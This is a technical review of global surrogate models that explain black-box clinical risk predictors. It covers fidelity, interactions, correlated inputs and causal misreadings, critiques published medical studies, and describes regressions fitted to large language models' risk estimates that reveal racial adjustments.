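Among the 200 patients with heart failure, 60 died and the black box predicted 60 deaths. The same is true of kidney disease, and actual and predicted deaths both total 90 overall. The surrogate and the outcome regression therefore coincide, with a coefficient of 0.92 for each condition, or an odds ratio of 2.5. These coefficients describe the patients fairly, and a cardiologist would find them plausible, but they misrepresent the black box, which gives patients with heart failure alone a 5% risk, compared with 25% for patients with neither condition. A fidelity check would reveal the problem, since the surrogate's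 R² on probabilities is only 0.42, but it can't be detected from the coefficients alone.

*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies this condition, which it calls multiaccuracy. A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction is right within each of a chosen collection of groups. The paper proves that a model can be multiaccurate even if no transformation of its predictions correlates with the outcome. For example, suppose a black box predicts the risk of death for four groups of 100 patients. Two of the groups have diabetes. One has a predicted risk of 100% and half of its patients die, and the other has a predicted risk of 50% and all of its patients die. The other two groups don't have diabetes. One has a predicted risk of 0% and half of its patients die, and the other has a predicted risk of 50% and none of its patients die.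 Half the patients die at each predicted risk, so the predictions don't help tell who will die. Yet the average prediction is correct for patients with diabetes (75%) and for those without (25%). A surrogate with diabetes as its only input would have a coefficient of 2.2, the same as in the outcome regression.

### How often the condition holds

Real black boxes are seldom that bad, and training pushes them towards meeting the condition. Suppose a network predicts an average risk of 15% for patients with diabetes, but 20% of them die. Raising its log-odds slightly for all these patients would reduce its training loss, so a network that can make this adjustment can still improve.

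Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove this idea formally in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. If a network's errors are correlated with a pattern that a small network of k units could detect, correcting for that pattern would lower the squared error, and the corrected model would be a network only slightly larger than the original. So a network with nearly the lowest error possible for its size can't have errors strongly correlated with such a pattern, except at the few sizes where slightly larger networks do much better. For k = 8 and inputs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the average of x(p−y) is at most 0.1 for all but 1,000 network sizes, and at most 0.01 for all but 100,000. These guarantees are loose, and they don't cover whether ordinary training finds such a network or how much data it needs.

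*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* also provides some experimental support. It tested models ranging from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, and those whose predicted probabilities were accurate overall without further correction tended to be fairly accurate within subgroups too. If a hospital develops and tests a good model on its own patients, a soft-label surrogate should therefore look much like an outcome regression.

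The match is less exact for other ways of fitting the surrogate. Least squares on the log-odds gives the equations Σxᵢⱼ(zᵢ−vᵢ) = 0, where vᵢ is the black box's log-odds. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) notes the standard property that least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every input. No outcome regression solves the corresponding equations, because a recorded death or survival would have infinite log-odds. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) shows that, with an L1 penalty, the soft-label equations hold only up to an error set by the size of the penalty.

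The condition can fail altogether if the black box comes from another hospital or an earlier decade, or if its developers left out an input that predicts death. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) study what happens when scientists use a model's predictions in place of measured outcomes. They call the average of x(p−y) the rectifier because it measures how far the predictions bias a logistic regression and lets a scientist correct the bias. In all their applications, intervals calculated from predictions alone missed the true value. For example, predictions based on the protein model AlphaFold overstated the odds ratio between chemical modification of a protein and disorder in its structure. These intervals were also very narrow, so a miss could be small. An auditor can use such a gap, which those scientists would treat as an error, as evidence of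 how the black box differs from the data.

### Comparing the surrogate with an outcome regression

The remedy is to fit both regressions and compare them. Tan and colleagues named their method Distill-and-Compare after these two steps. Both models must be of the same type and use the same inputs and patients, because otherwise a difference between them could come from how they were fitted.

They tested the method on a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The public data had 16 features, and the police said the score used only eight. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The outcome model also gave weight to the unused features, so those features helped predict shootings. An auditor with only the outcome model would have wrongly concluded that the score relied on them.

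Tan and colleagues also compared the two models for COMPAS, a reoffending score whose workings were known only to the company. The models showed similar effects for previous offences, and for age between 20 and 70. But the score's surrogate assigned more risk to African Americans than the outcomes warranted, less to white people, and more to women. They list several possible reasons, including small numbers (only 19% of the people were women), a score too simple to represent interactions, and inputs missing from the data. Distinguishing between these reasons would require further tests.

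Chance can also make the surrogate's coefficient differ from the outcome regression's. Suppose 60 of 300 dialysis patients die and the black box predicts 66 deaths among them, while everyone else has a 10% risk in both the records and the predictions. With dialysis as the only input, the surrogate's coefficient is 0.93 and the outcome regression's is 0.81. But if each of the 300 patients has a 20% risk, the number of deaths has a standard deviation of about 7, so even a perfect black box would often be off by six or more deaths. To get an interval for the difference, the analyst should resample the patients repeatedly and refit both regressions on each sample. Tan and colleagues use a similar scheme, which accounts for the correlation between the two fits.

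Tan and colleagues also treat agreement between the surrogate and the outcome model as a reason to trust the surrogate. This is weak evidence for a plain logistic regression. In the heart-failure example, the two regressions agreed perfectly, yet the surrogate was a poor copy of the black box. Agreement was stronger evidence for Tan and colleagues' own models, which were more flexible, with a curve for each input and optional interactions. When a surrogate matches the outcome regression and has high fidelity, a reader can conclude that the black box combines these inputs much as they combine in the data. If its fidelity is low, its ranking describes the patients but is little evidence about the black box.

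### Interactions

A logistic regression gives each input one coefficient, but a black box may respond to an input differently depending on the others. Suppose the black box's log-odds are

$$v = -2 + A + B + 2AB$$

where A and B are yes/no inputs that occur independently. A raises the log-odds by 1 in patients without B and by 3 in patients with B. To find the surrogate's coefficients, let π_A and π_B be the shares of patients with each input, and split the product into parts:

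$$AB = \pi_B A + \pi_A B - \pi_A\pi_B + (A-\pi_A)(B-\pi_B)$$

The last term is uncorrelated with both A and B, so least squares leaves it out. The surrogate's coefficients are therefore 1 + 2π_B for A and 1 + 2π_A for B. If each input is present in half the patients, both coefficients are 2.0, and R² on log-odds is 0.89. If A is still present in half the patients but B in only 5%, the coefficients are 1.1 for A and 2.0 for B, and R² is 0.91. The black box is the same in both cases, but A and B are no longer tied. B ranks first by raw coefficient, while A ranks first by standardised coefficient, at 0.55 against 0.44.

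| Patient | Black box's log-odds | Surrogate, B in 50% | Surrogate, B in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | −2 | −2.5 | −2.05 |
| A only | −1 | −0.5 | −0.95 |
| B only | −1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

The overall fit improves slightly when B is rare, but it gets much worse for patients who have B. For a patient with B alone, the black box predicts a risk of 27% and the surrogate predicts 49%. These errors barely affect R² because only one patient in 20 has B.

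An interaction can also hide an input completely. If the black box's log-odds were −2 − A + B + 2AB, A would lower them by 1 in patients without B and raise them by 1 in patients with B. If each input is present in half the patients, these effects cancel and A's coefficient is exactly zero. R² is still 0.80, so an analyst might accept the surrogate and report that the black box does not use A.

*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function being approximated is non-linear. Two hospitals could therefore fit surrogates to the same black box and publish different feature rankings without either making a mistake. A hospital whose patients vary less may also get higher fidelity, because most curves look straight over a short range. *Models as Approximations II* (2016)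 extends the dependence on the input distribution to other types of regression, which covers surrogates fitted to soft labels.

The same theory shows why an analyst shouldn't rely on the standard errors printed by regression software. The usual formulas account only for noise in the outcomes. But a surrogate's coefficients vary from sample to sample even without noise, because different patients fall on different parts of a curved function. The bootstrap captures this variation. Buja and colleagues found that bootstrap standard errors ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 times the usual ones even in an ordinary regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts.

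Adding the product AB to the surrogate makes the fit in this example perfect, but the ranking still depends on how the inputs are coded. With inputs coded 0 and 1, the coefficients of A, B and AB are 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction looks twice as important as either input. With inputs coded −1 and 1, the coefficients are 1, 1 and 0.5, so it looks half as important, although the predictions are identical. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports large disparities of this kind, including contradictions, in models trained on several real datasets. Its solution counts as interaction only what no smaller set of inputs can account for. Here, that again gives A and B the coefficients 1 + 2π_B and 1 + 2π_A. These still depend on the population, so the analyst has to state which population they apply to.

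### Correlated inputs

An input that the black box does not use can receive a large coefficient because it is correlated with one that it does use. Suppose the black box's log-odds equal x₁, a standardised input, and the surrogate's table also contains x₂, another standardised input whose correlation with x₁ is ρ = 0.9. With an L2 penalty of strength λ on the mean squared error, the coefficients solve

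$$(1+\lambda)\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2 = 1, \qquad \rho\beta_1 + (1+\lambda)\beta_2 = \rho$$

For λ = 0.1 the solution is β₁ = 0.725 and β₂ = 0.225, with an R² of 0.985. The unused input has almost a quarter of the total weight, a problem that can't be detected from the R². This happens because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one. The correct coefficients, 1 and 0, give no error but a penalty of 0.1, whereas the ridge solution has an error of 0.015 and a penalty of 0.058, for a lower total of 0.073.

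Without a penalty, least squares recovers 1 and 0 exactly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) states that a linear regression cannot determine the separate influences of correlated inputs. This is too strong for a surrogate of a linear black box, whose outputs contain no noise. An L1 penalty of the same strength also does well here, giving 0.95 and 0. But if x₁ were missing from the table, an unpenalised surrogate would give x₂ a coefficient of 0.9, with an R² of 0.81, even though the black box does not use x₂.

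Removing the penalty doesn't help if the black box is non-linear. Suppose it uses only a patient's number of previous admissions, and adds 0, 1 or 4 to the log-odds for 0, 1 or 2 admissions. The table also has a flag for "frequent attender", which is 1 for patients with two admissions. The surrogate fits perfectly with a coefficient of 1 for the number of admissions and 2 for the flag. Even an R² of 1 does not show that the black box uses the flag, because the flag's coefficient only makes up for the surrogate's linear treatment of admissions.

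Tan and colleagues deliberately include race in the surrogate when they look for discrimination, even if the black box never received it, because a model can reproduce a racial difference through correlated inputs such as income or education. A nonzero coefficient on race then suggests that predictions differ by race among people who are alike on the other inputs, at least as far as the surrogate can represent those inputs. It is not evidence that the black box uses race directly.

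### Several surrogates for one black box

Correlated inputs also allow surrogates with different rankings to fit almost equally well. Keep the black box that uses only x₁, and move a share c of the weight to x₂, so that the surrogate's log-odds are (1−c)x₁ + cx₂. Its error for each patient is c(x₁−x₂), and since x₁−x₂ has variance 2(1−ρ),

$$R^2 = 1 - 2(1-\rho)c^2$$

| Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | R² if ρ = 0.9 | R² if ρ = 0.99 |
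|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.995 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.928 | 0.993 |
| 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.980 |

When the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, as closely related measurements can, a surrogate that ranks the unused input first has an R² of 0.993. A surrogate that omits the only input the black box uses still has an R² of 0.98, and most analysts would accept either surrogate.

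Two careful analysts could get different rankings by choosing different penalties. Islam and colleagues list this variety among the drawbacks of global surrogates, and give the example of decision trees with different structures that all explain the same black box. Someone who wants a model to look good could also choose a surrogate that gives a favorable ranking.

Reporting one score for a group of highly correlated inputs reduces the problem. In every row of the table the two coefficients add up to 1, and at a correlation of 0.9 the standard deviation of their combined contribution stays between 0.97 and 1. The surrogates divide the weight between x₁ and x₂ differently, but the importance of the pair is nearly the same in all of them. A hospital might therefore report "kidney function" as one line in the ranking instead of listing creatinine, urea and estimated filtration rate separately.

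### Why a coefficient is not the effect of treating a risk factor

Reading a large coefficient for smoking as the amount by which quitting would reduce a patient's risk is often wrong, even in an outcome regression with no black box. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this error after the second table in medical papers, where it often occurs. That table lists adjusted odds ratios for every variable in one model as if they all meant the same thing.

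Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of contracting HIV, and that all three affect stroke. Under these assumptions, the HIV coefficient in a logistic regression with all three inputs is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke at a given age and level of smoking. The coefficients for smoking and age are also causal effects, but not total effects. The smoking coefficient excludes any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely, because the regression compares people with the same HIV status. The age coefficient excludes any effect that age has through smoking or HIV.

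The coefficients for smoking and age can lose even this limited meaning if an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still valid, because adjusting for smoking and age removes the confounding. But the smoking coefficient mixes the effect of smoking with that of the unmeasured factor. The age coefficient is also biased. Among people who smoke the same amount, those whose age makes smoking less likely will more often have the unmeasured factor, so age becomes associated with it. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out that a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable, though the right adjustments differ between variables. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. A feature ranking instead takes all its coefficients from one model.

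Odds ratios are also noncollapsible, a complication that Westreich and Greenland avoid by assuming that strokes are uncommon. Suppose input A raises the risk from 10% to 25% in one half of the patients and from 50% to 75% in the other half, and is equally common in both, so there is no confounding. The odds ratio is 3 in each half. In all patients together, the risk goes from 30% to 50%, an odds ratio of 2.3. A soft-label surrogate would therefore give A a coefficient of 1.10 if the table recorded which half each patient belonged to, and 0.85 if it did not.

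A surrogate's coefficients describe the black box's predicted risks. Even if those predictions are perfect, a treatment's coefficient can have the opposite sign from its true effect. Suppose a treatment halves the odds of death, cutting the risk from 40% to 25% in severely ill patients and from 10% to about 5% in others. Doctors give it to 800 of 1,000 severely ill patients and 200 of 1,000 others. A black box that uses both treatment and severity predicts every patient's risk exactly. An analyst then fits a soft-label surrogate using treatment but not severity. The average predicted risk is 21% among treated patients and 16% among untreated ones, so treatment gets a coefficient of +0.34, the same as in a regression on actual outcomes. The true effect on the log-odds is −0.69, so a doctor who took the coefficient as the effect of treatment would withhold it from patients it helps.

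## Clinical studies that fitted surrogates on patient records

Clinical studies that fit a global surrogate are hard to find, partly because researchers use several names for the method. *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* (Yang, Ye and Xia, 2022) lists six medical studies under "surrogate models", but all six give local explanations, mostly with LIME. It classifies the global surrogate of Che and colleagues as "knowledge distillation". Most of the global surrogate studies are also small, which makes their feature rankings less certain than they look.

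### A ten-term formula for silent atrial fibrillation

Lan and colleagues wanted to predict silent episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. Pacemakers record these episodes even when the patient notices nothing. Over 12 months, 39 of 124 pacemaker patients had an episode longer than 30 seconds. The researchers trained a neural network on 27 routine measurements and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients is used in turn to test a network trained on the rest. The network had a mean AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.740 for a logistic regression trained on the outcomes.

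They then distilled the network into a logistic regression with ten inputs, which they offer as a risk score for clinics. The table below gives its coefficients, except the intercept, which is −17.8. The standardised sizes use the standard deviations among all 124 patients. The figure for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases, is approximate because the formula uses the logarithm of LDH.

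| Input | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised size | Rank by raw coefficient | Rank by standardised size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left atrial diameter (mm) | +0.407 | 4.7 | 1.91 | 6 | 1 |
| Male sex | −1.811 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 |
| Left ventricular volume (mL) | −0.023 | 32.1 | 0.74 | 8 | 3 |
| LDH (logarithm) | +2.026 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| Coronary heart disease | −1.336 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 3 | 5 |
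| Left ventricular wall thickness (mm) | −0.440 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 5 | 6 |
| Body mass index (kg/m²) | −0.129 | 3.7 | 0.48 | 7 | 7 |
| Hypertension | −0.572 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 4 | 8 |
| Septal E/e′ (an estimate of filling pressure) | +0.005 | 6.5 | 0.03 | 9 | 9 |
| Kidney filtration rate (mL/min/1.73 m²) | −0.001 | 17.8 | 0.02 | 10 | 10 |

Left atrial diameter ranks only sixth by raw coefficient, behind hypertension and wall thickness. But each extra millimetre multiplies the predicted odds by 1.5, and a 5 mm difference, which is common among these patients, multiplies them by nearly eight. On the standardised scale it ranks first by a wide margin, and it also came first in the SHAP ranking of the network's inputs. Standardising also moves left ventricular volume from eighth to third, because one millilitre is a very small unit for a chamber that holds about 118 ml.

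The two rankings agree less well further down. Hypertension is fifth by SHAP but eighth by standardised size. Kidney filtration rate is among the top ten by SHAP but has almost no effect in the formula. A fall from 75 to 30, which would mean serious kidney disease, raises the predicted odds by only 4%. The network may respond to kidney function in a way that a straight line misses, or other inputs in the formula may carry the same information.

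Choosing the ten inputs by SHAP also kept a plausible predictor out of the formula. NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, averaged 926 pg/mL in patients who had episodes and 394 in those who did not, but it did not rank in the top ten. The researchers suggest that it reflects pressure in the atrium at the time of the test and is of little use for predicting later episodes. Alternatively, the network may get much of the same information from atrial diameter. Readers can't use the formula to decide between these explanations, because it has no term for NT-proBNP.

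### Why hypertension appears to be protective

Under a literal reading of the formula, hypertension cuts the odds of an episode by 44% and coronary heart disease cuts them by 74%. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their results for sex, body mass index and hypertension are unexpected, and argue that these results show the need for models that combine many variables.

A simpler explanation is that the network probably picked up the negative associations between episodes and both hypertension and coronary disease from the patients it was trained on. Either association could be due to chance. Of the 39 patients with episodes, 24 had hypertension, compared with 60 of the 85 without episodes, an odds ratio of 0.67 (95% confidence interval about 0.30 to 1.48). Coronary disease was present in 6 of the 39 and 27 of the 85, an odds ratio of 0.39 (0.15 to 1.04).

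Patient selection may have contributed. Lan and colleagues excluded 91 of their 237 patients because they already had a diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation or developed symptomatic episodes after receiving the pacemaker. If hypertension tends to bring on fibrillation earlier, many of the people it affected would have been among those 91. The exclusion also makes the formula harder to use, because a doctor can't know at implantation which patients will later develop symptoms.

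Several of the negative coefficients may also together correct for body size. Large people tend to have large hearts, so an atrium of 42 mm is more likely to be abnormal in a small woman than in a large man. The formula adds risk for a wide atrium and subtracts it for male sex, a high body mass index, a large ventricle and a thick ventricular wall, so it may be detecting atria that are large for the patient. In that case, the coefficient of −1.81 for male sex would not mean that being male in itself lowers the network's predicted risk.

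### How closely the formula matches the network

Lan and colleagues report how closely the formula matched the network for only one of the five folds, the one where the network performed best. The formula kept 99.1% of the network's AUC in that fold, but the two AUCs are consistent with a fold of only 24 patients, 7 with episodes and 17 without. That gives 119 pairs of one patient with episodes and one without. The network would have ordered 106 of these pairs correctly and the formula 105, so the 0.9% difference would come from a single pair.

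The correlation of 0.909 between the two models' probabilities is more informative. With 24 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.96. The correlation also means R² can't be higher than 0.83, so the formula doesn't account for at least a sixth of the variation in the network's predictions. The mean absolute error of 0.116 is large enough to matter near the 50% threshold that the researchers use to define high risk.

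They also tested both models on 35 patients who received pacemakers about a year later. They call this external validation, although the patients came from the same hospital and were followed for six months instead of twelve. Ten of these patients had episodes. The network and the formula both had an AUC of 0.788, which means that each correctly ranked 197 of the 250 pairs made up of one patient with episodes and one without, though not necessarily the same 197. Because so few patients had episodes, the 95% interval for each AUC runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.97.

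### A surrogate without the images

Leaving out some of the black box's inputs can cause a larger loss of fidelity. Yang and Hu (2026), in *BCMM*, describe a network that predicts whether any breast cancer will remain after drug treatment given before surgery. Its inputs are three slices of an MRI scan and eight clinical variables, including age, race and the receptors found on the tumour. Its mean AUC was 0.826 in cross-validation on 201 patients, 145 of whom had remaining cancer.

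To find out which clinical variables mattered, Yang and Hu fitted a surrogate to the network's probabilities using the eight clinical variables and no information from the images. Each patient's probability came from a network that had not trained on that patient, so it could not reflect a memorised case. The probabilities therefore came from five separately trained networks, and the surrogate describes a mixture of the five.

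The surrogate was a random forest, an average of many decision trees, which has no coefficients. The study therefore measured importance by shuffling each input in turn and checking how much worse the forest matched the network. A category that combines hormone-receptor and HER2 status ranked first, along with age, followed by progesterone-receptor status and race. Unlike coefficients, these scores have no sign, so they don't show whether the predicted risk was higher or lower for any racial group.

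The forest had an R² of 0.628 and a mean absolute error of 0.156, or about 16 percentage points on average. Yang and Hu call this "apparent" fidelity because they fitted and tested the forest on the same patients. Forests usually match their training data much better than new data, so fidelity on new patients is probably lower.

The missing images must account for some of the gap. When Yang and Hu retrained the network without images, its accuracy fell from 68% to 51%. The AUC also fell, from 0.795 to 0.744 on the pooled predictions, though that difference could be due to chance. A ranking of eight clinical variables leaves out the scan, so a reader could easily conclude that the network relies mostly on receptor status and age. The surrogate can also attribute to clinical variables what the network finds in the images. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, for example, which affects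 how an MRI scan looks, so age might be important in the surrogate partly for that reason. One remedy would be to add readable measurements from the scan, such as tumour volume, which researchers had already linked to prognosis in the same trial.

Yang and Hu warn that the ranking describes the surrogate and is not a direct attribution for the network or evidence of causes. They also point out that the top category is derived from the separate receptor variables, so shuffling one of them leaves much of its information in place. Shuffling all the receptor variables together and giving them a single score would avoid this problem.

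### Earlier studies with trees

In *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019) used a random forest with 13 inputs to predict which of 23,095 people would develop hypertension in the ten years after a treadmill test. The forest had an AUC of 0.93. They applied seven explanation methods to it, including a single decision tree fitted to its predictions.

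A tree with three levels of questions had an R² of about 0.3, and one with four levels about 0.4. Elshawi and colleagues call the first a very poor approximation and the second still not good. The low values are unsurprising, because three yes/no questions can sort patients into at most eight groups, each with one prediction. The researchers also found strong interactions between the forest's inputs, so a logistic regression without interaction terms might also have approximated the forest poorly.

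The small tree is also easy to misread. The researchers report that the forest's average predicted risk fell as exercise capacity, a measure of fitness, rose. Yet the tree predicts more low-risk patients among people who are 50 or younger, have a resting diastolic pressure of 83 or less, and have an exercise capacity of at most 12.9 METs, which might suggest that being less fit is protective. This result probably reflects the size of each group, since the average capacity was 10.2 METs and most people were below 12.9.

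Permutation importance, computed on the forest itself, ranked age first, resting systolic pressure second and a history of coronary disease last. Age is also central to the surrogate trees, so even a poor surrogate can identify the most important input. An R² of 0.4 gives little reason to trust a surrogate's ranking of the other inputs.

The 2015 intensive-care study by Che and colleagues shows how a ranking can change with the network. Using a method they called mimic learning, they fitted boosted trees to several networks that predicted death among the same 398 children. The inputs were 27 variables recorded once and 21 others measured over up to four days, 109 values in all. In the trees fitted to one network, the top inputs were mean airway pressure on day 1 and the change in an oxygen ratio on day 1. In the trees fitted to another, the top input was the oxygenation index on day 1, which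 was not among the top four for the first network.

The two networks may have relied on different measurements, or the students may have used different versions of the same information, since doctors calculate the oxygenation index from airway pressure and oxygen levels. The scores for all 109 inputs add up to 1, and the highest in the first student was 0.031. Small changes could easily reorder inputs with scores that low.

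One of their networks received only the daily measurements, while its student could also use the 27 fixed facts. Any importance assigned to a fixed fact in the student would have misdescribed that network. The student's four highest-ranked inputs for predicting death were all daily measurements. This check is useful because it needs no extra data, and an analyst often knows at least one input that the black box does not receive.

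### Recent studies that replace the black box

*Predicting Intramyocardial Hemorrhage Before Reperfusion in STEMI Patients* is one of several recent studies that use similar methods for a different purpose. It distilled black-box teacher models into an explainable network, then converted that network into a bedside points score for predicting bleeding into the heart muscle after a severe heart attack. The study used only 70% of the patients to select inputs, train the teachers and distill them. It then applied the finished score to a new group of patients without refitting it or changing its thresholds. This is a stronger test of a score than the one in the atrial-fibrillation study, which used a single fold and 35 later patients.

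If doctors use a score like this in place of the black box, its points show exactly how it makes predictions, and fidelity to the original model matters much less than accuracy. The same is true of the formula from Lan and colleagues, who use the regression as a clinical score and explain the network with other methods, mainly SHAP.

Huang and colleagues use their network alongside a regression fitted to recorded survival. In one what-if example, a patient who died had an average predicted risk of 86.5%. Their tool projects that the risk would have been 96.9% with 20% less activity by surgical staff. For a patient who survived, it projects a rise from 46.0% to 50.6%. Both projections come from the regression's coefficients. These may reflect who was in the data, since the researchers excluded patients who died too soon to have a full 15 months of records. Clinicians who reviewed the system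 asked whether the patients being compared had the same stage of cancer and the same treatment.

| Study | Black box and simpler model | Training target | Fitting population | Reported fidelity | Ranking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | neural networks; boosted trees | networks' probabilities | children in intensive care, 398 in the dataset | none, only AUC against outcomes | trees' importance scores |
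| Elshawi and colleagues | random forest; single trees | forest's predictions | people who had a treadmill test, 23,095 in the dataset | R² about 0.3 and 0.4 | none for the trees; shuffling for the forest |
| Lan and colleagues | neural network; logistic regression | network's predictions | pacemaker patients, 124 in the dataset | correlation 0.909 and mean error 0.116, on one fold | SHAP for the network; raw coefficients published for the regression |
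| Yang and Hu | image and clinical network; random forest | network's probabilities | 201 breast cancer patients | R² 0.628 and mean error 0.156, on the fitting patients | shuffling the surrogate's inputs |
| Huang and colleagues | graph network; logistic regression | recorded survival | cancer patients, 505 in the dataset, one row per week | stability across retraining, which is not fidelity | coefficient × value |

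### What the reports leave out

The most common gap in these studies is that they don't properly measure fidelity on patients held out from fitting. Many papers instead report how much of the teacher's AUC the student retains. For example, *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) distils large pretrained tabular models into smaller ones that run at least 26 times faster, and tests them on 16 health datasets with yes/no outcomes. One kind of boosted trees retained 98.8% to 99.6% of the teachers' AUC, and two others could reach or exceed 100%.

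A figure above 100% is also evidence that the student does not match its teacher exactly. In the study by Che and colleagues, for example, the best student for predicting death had an AUC of 0.779, while its teacher had 0.746. None of the clinical studies in the table reports fidelity separately for groups of patients, such as men and women.

The studies also lack a comparison with an outcome regression on the same inputs, even where the researchers had nearly everything they needed. Lan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on recorded episodes, and Yang and Hu trained one on the eight clinical variables, but both teams used these models only to benchmark accuracy. If Lan and colleagues had refitted theirs with the formula's ten inputs and reported its coefficients beside the formula's, readers could have seen whether the negative sign for hypertension was specific to the network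 or also appeared in a simple model of the same patients.

The reports give little information about how much the ranking would change with different data. The error bars in Yang and Hu's ranking show only how the scores vary when they reshuffle the inputs, using the same forest and patients. Even bootstrap intervals would leave out the effect of retraining the black box. Lan and colleagues' network had only 39 events to learn from, so it could change considerably if they trained it on a different set of 124 patients. Measuring the effect on the ranking would require retraining the network on resampled patients, distilling it again each time, and recording the rank of every input.

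## Regressions fitted to language models' answers about patients

Most of the clinical studies above had too few patients for a stable ranking. With a large language model, an analyst can invent as many patients as the budget allows. The model will usually return a risk estimate even if nobody trained it to predict that outcome. Inventing patients also keeps private records away from the company that runs the model. Han and colleagues add that a model's training data may include a real dataset, in which case its answers about those patients could be memorized.

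A language model has no fixed list of inputs. The pacemaker network of Lan and colleagues accepted only 27 measurements, but a language model's prompt (the text sent to it) can mention anything. The analyst therefore decides which factors can appear in the ranking by writing them into the prompt. Alternatively, the model can generate the list. *LAMP* fits a local linear surrogate whose inputs are the reasons a model gives, with the weight it assigns to each. This method tests how the model's stated reasons relate to its predictions, so it provides only indirect evidence of how the model uses a patient's age or blood pressure.

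### Twenty thousand simulated patients

Han and colleagues chose 20 established risk factors for cardiovascular disease and simulated 20,000 patients. They drew measurements such as blood pressure from wide, skewed distributions, and gave each patient an even chance of having each medical condition. They used a program to describe every patient in the same sentence format, beginning for example "64 year old female, without diabetes", and to add a request for the ten-year risk as a percentage. They sent each prompt ten times to each of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting about 200,000 answers per model, and fitted a linear regression to each model's answers.

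The regression predicts the percentage itself and not the log-odds, so each coefficient is a number of percentage points:

| Risk factor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Male sex | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Age, per 10 years | 7.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Systolic blood pressure, per 10 mmHg | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
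| Waist-hip ratio, per 1.0 | 0.426 | 3.948 | −0.313 |

Han and colleagues highlight the waist-hip ratio, whose coefficient is nine times as large for Claude as for GPT-4 and slightly negative for Gemini. But these coefficients are for a change of 1.0 in the ratio, which is far larger than the differences between people. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, the middle half of participants had ratios between 0.80 and 0.93. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range changes the predicted risk by 0.06 percentage points for GPT-4, 0.51 for Claude and −0.04 for Gemini. The models differ much more on diabetes, with a gap of nearly ten percentage points between GPT-4 and Gemini.

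### Race in estimates of kidney and lung function

Doctors use age, sex and creatinine to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and an equation from 2009 also raised the estimate for Black patients. Medical societies have since abandoned that adjustment because it has no sound biological basis and can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. The most important finding comes from Han and colleagues, who asked each model to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients described as Black or White, and fitted a regression with the same form as the 2009 equation.

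The multiplier for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude and 1.008 for Gemini, compared with 1.159 in the 2009 equation. If a White patient's estimate were 55, below the usual threshold of 60 for kidney disease, the estimate for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine would be about 63 from GPT-4 and 67 from Claude, both above the threshold.

Gemini's multiplier was close to 1, but its answers about lung capacity still differed by race. When Han and colleagues asked about lung capacity, Gemini's estimates were 0.24 litres lower for Black men than for White men of the same age and height. Claude's were 0.44 litres lower and GPT-4's only 0.01 litres lower, so GPT-4 had the smallest racial difference for men's lungs, although Gemini had the smallest for kidneys.

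The models tested are from 2023 and 2024, several generations older than those in use at the end of 2026. The results show that the method can detect a racial adjustment, but an analyst would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether a current model makes one.

### What independent risk factors gain and lose

Han and colleagues drew each risk factor independently of the others, which avoids the problem of correlated inputs and makes the simulation work like a randomised experiment on the language model. Race has no systematic relationship with creatinine or age among the simulated patients, so its coefficient measures the average effect of changing "White" to "Black" in the prompt, even if the regression approximates the rest of the model's behaviour badly.

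The drawback is that many of the simulated patients are implausible. A patient without diabetes can have the blood sugar of someone with severe diabetes, and one with kidney disease can have normal creatinine. Only one in 32 simulated patients has none of diabetes, hypertension, abnormal blood fats, atrial fibrillation and kidney disease. In UK Biobank, at least 62% of people had none of them, counting people as having hypertension only if they were treated for it.

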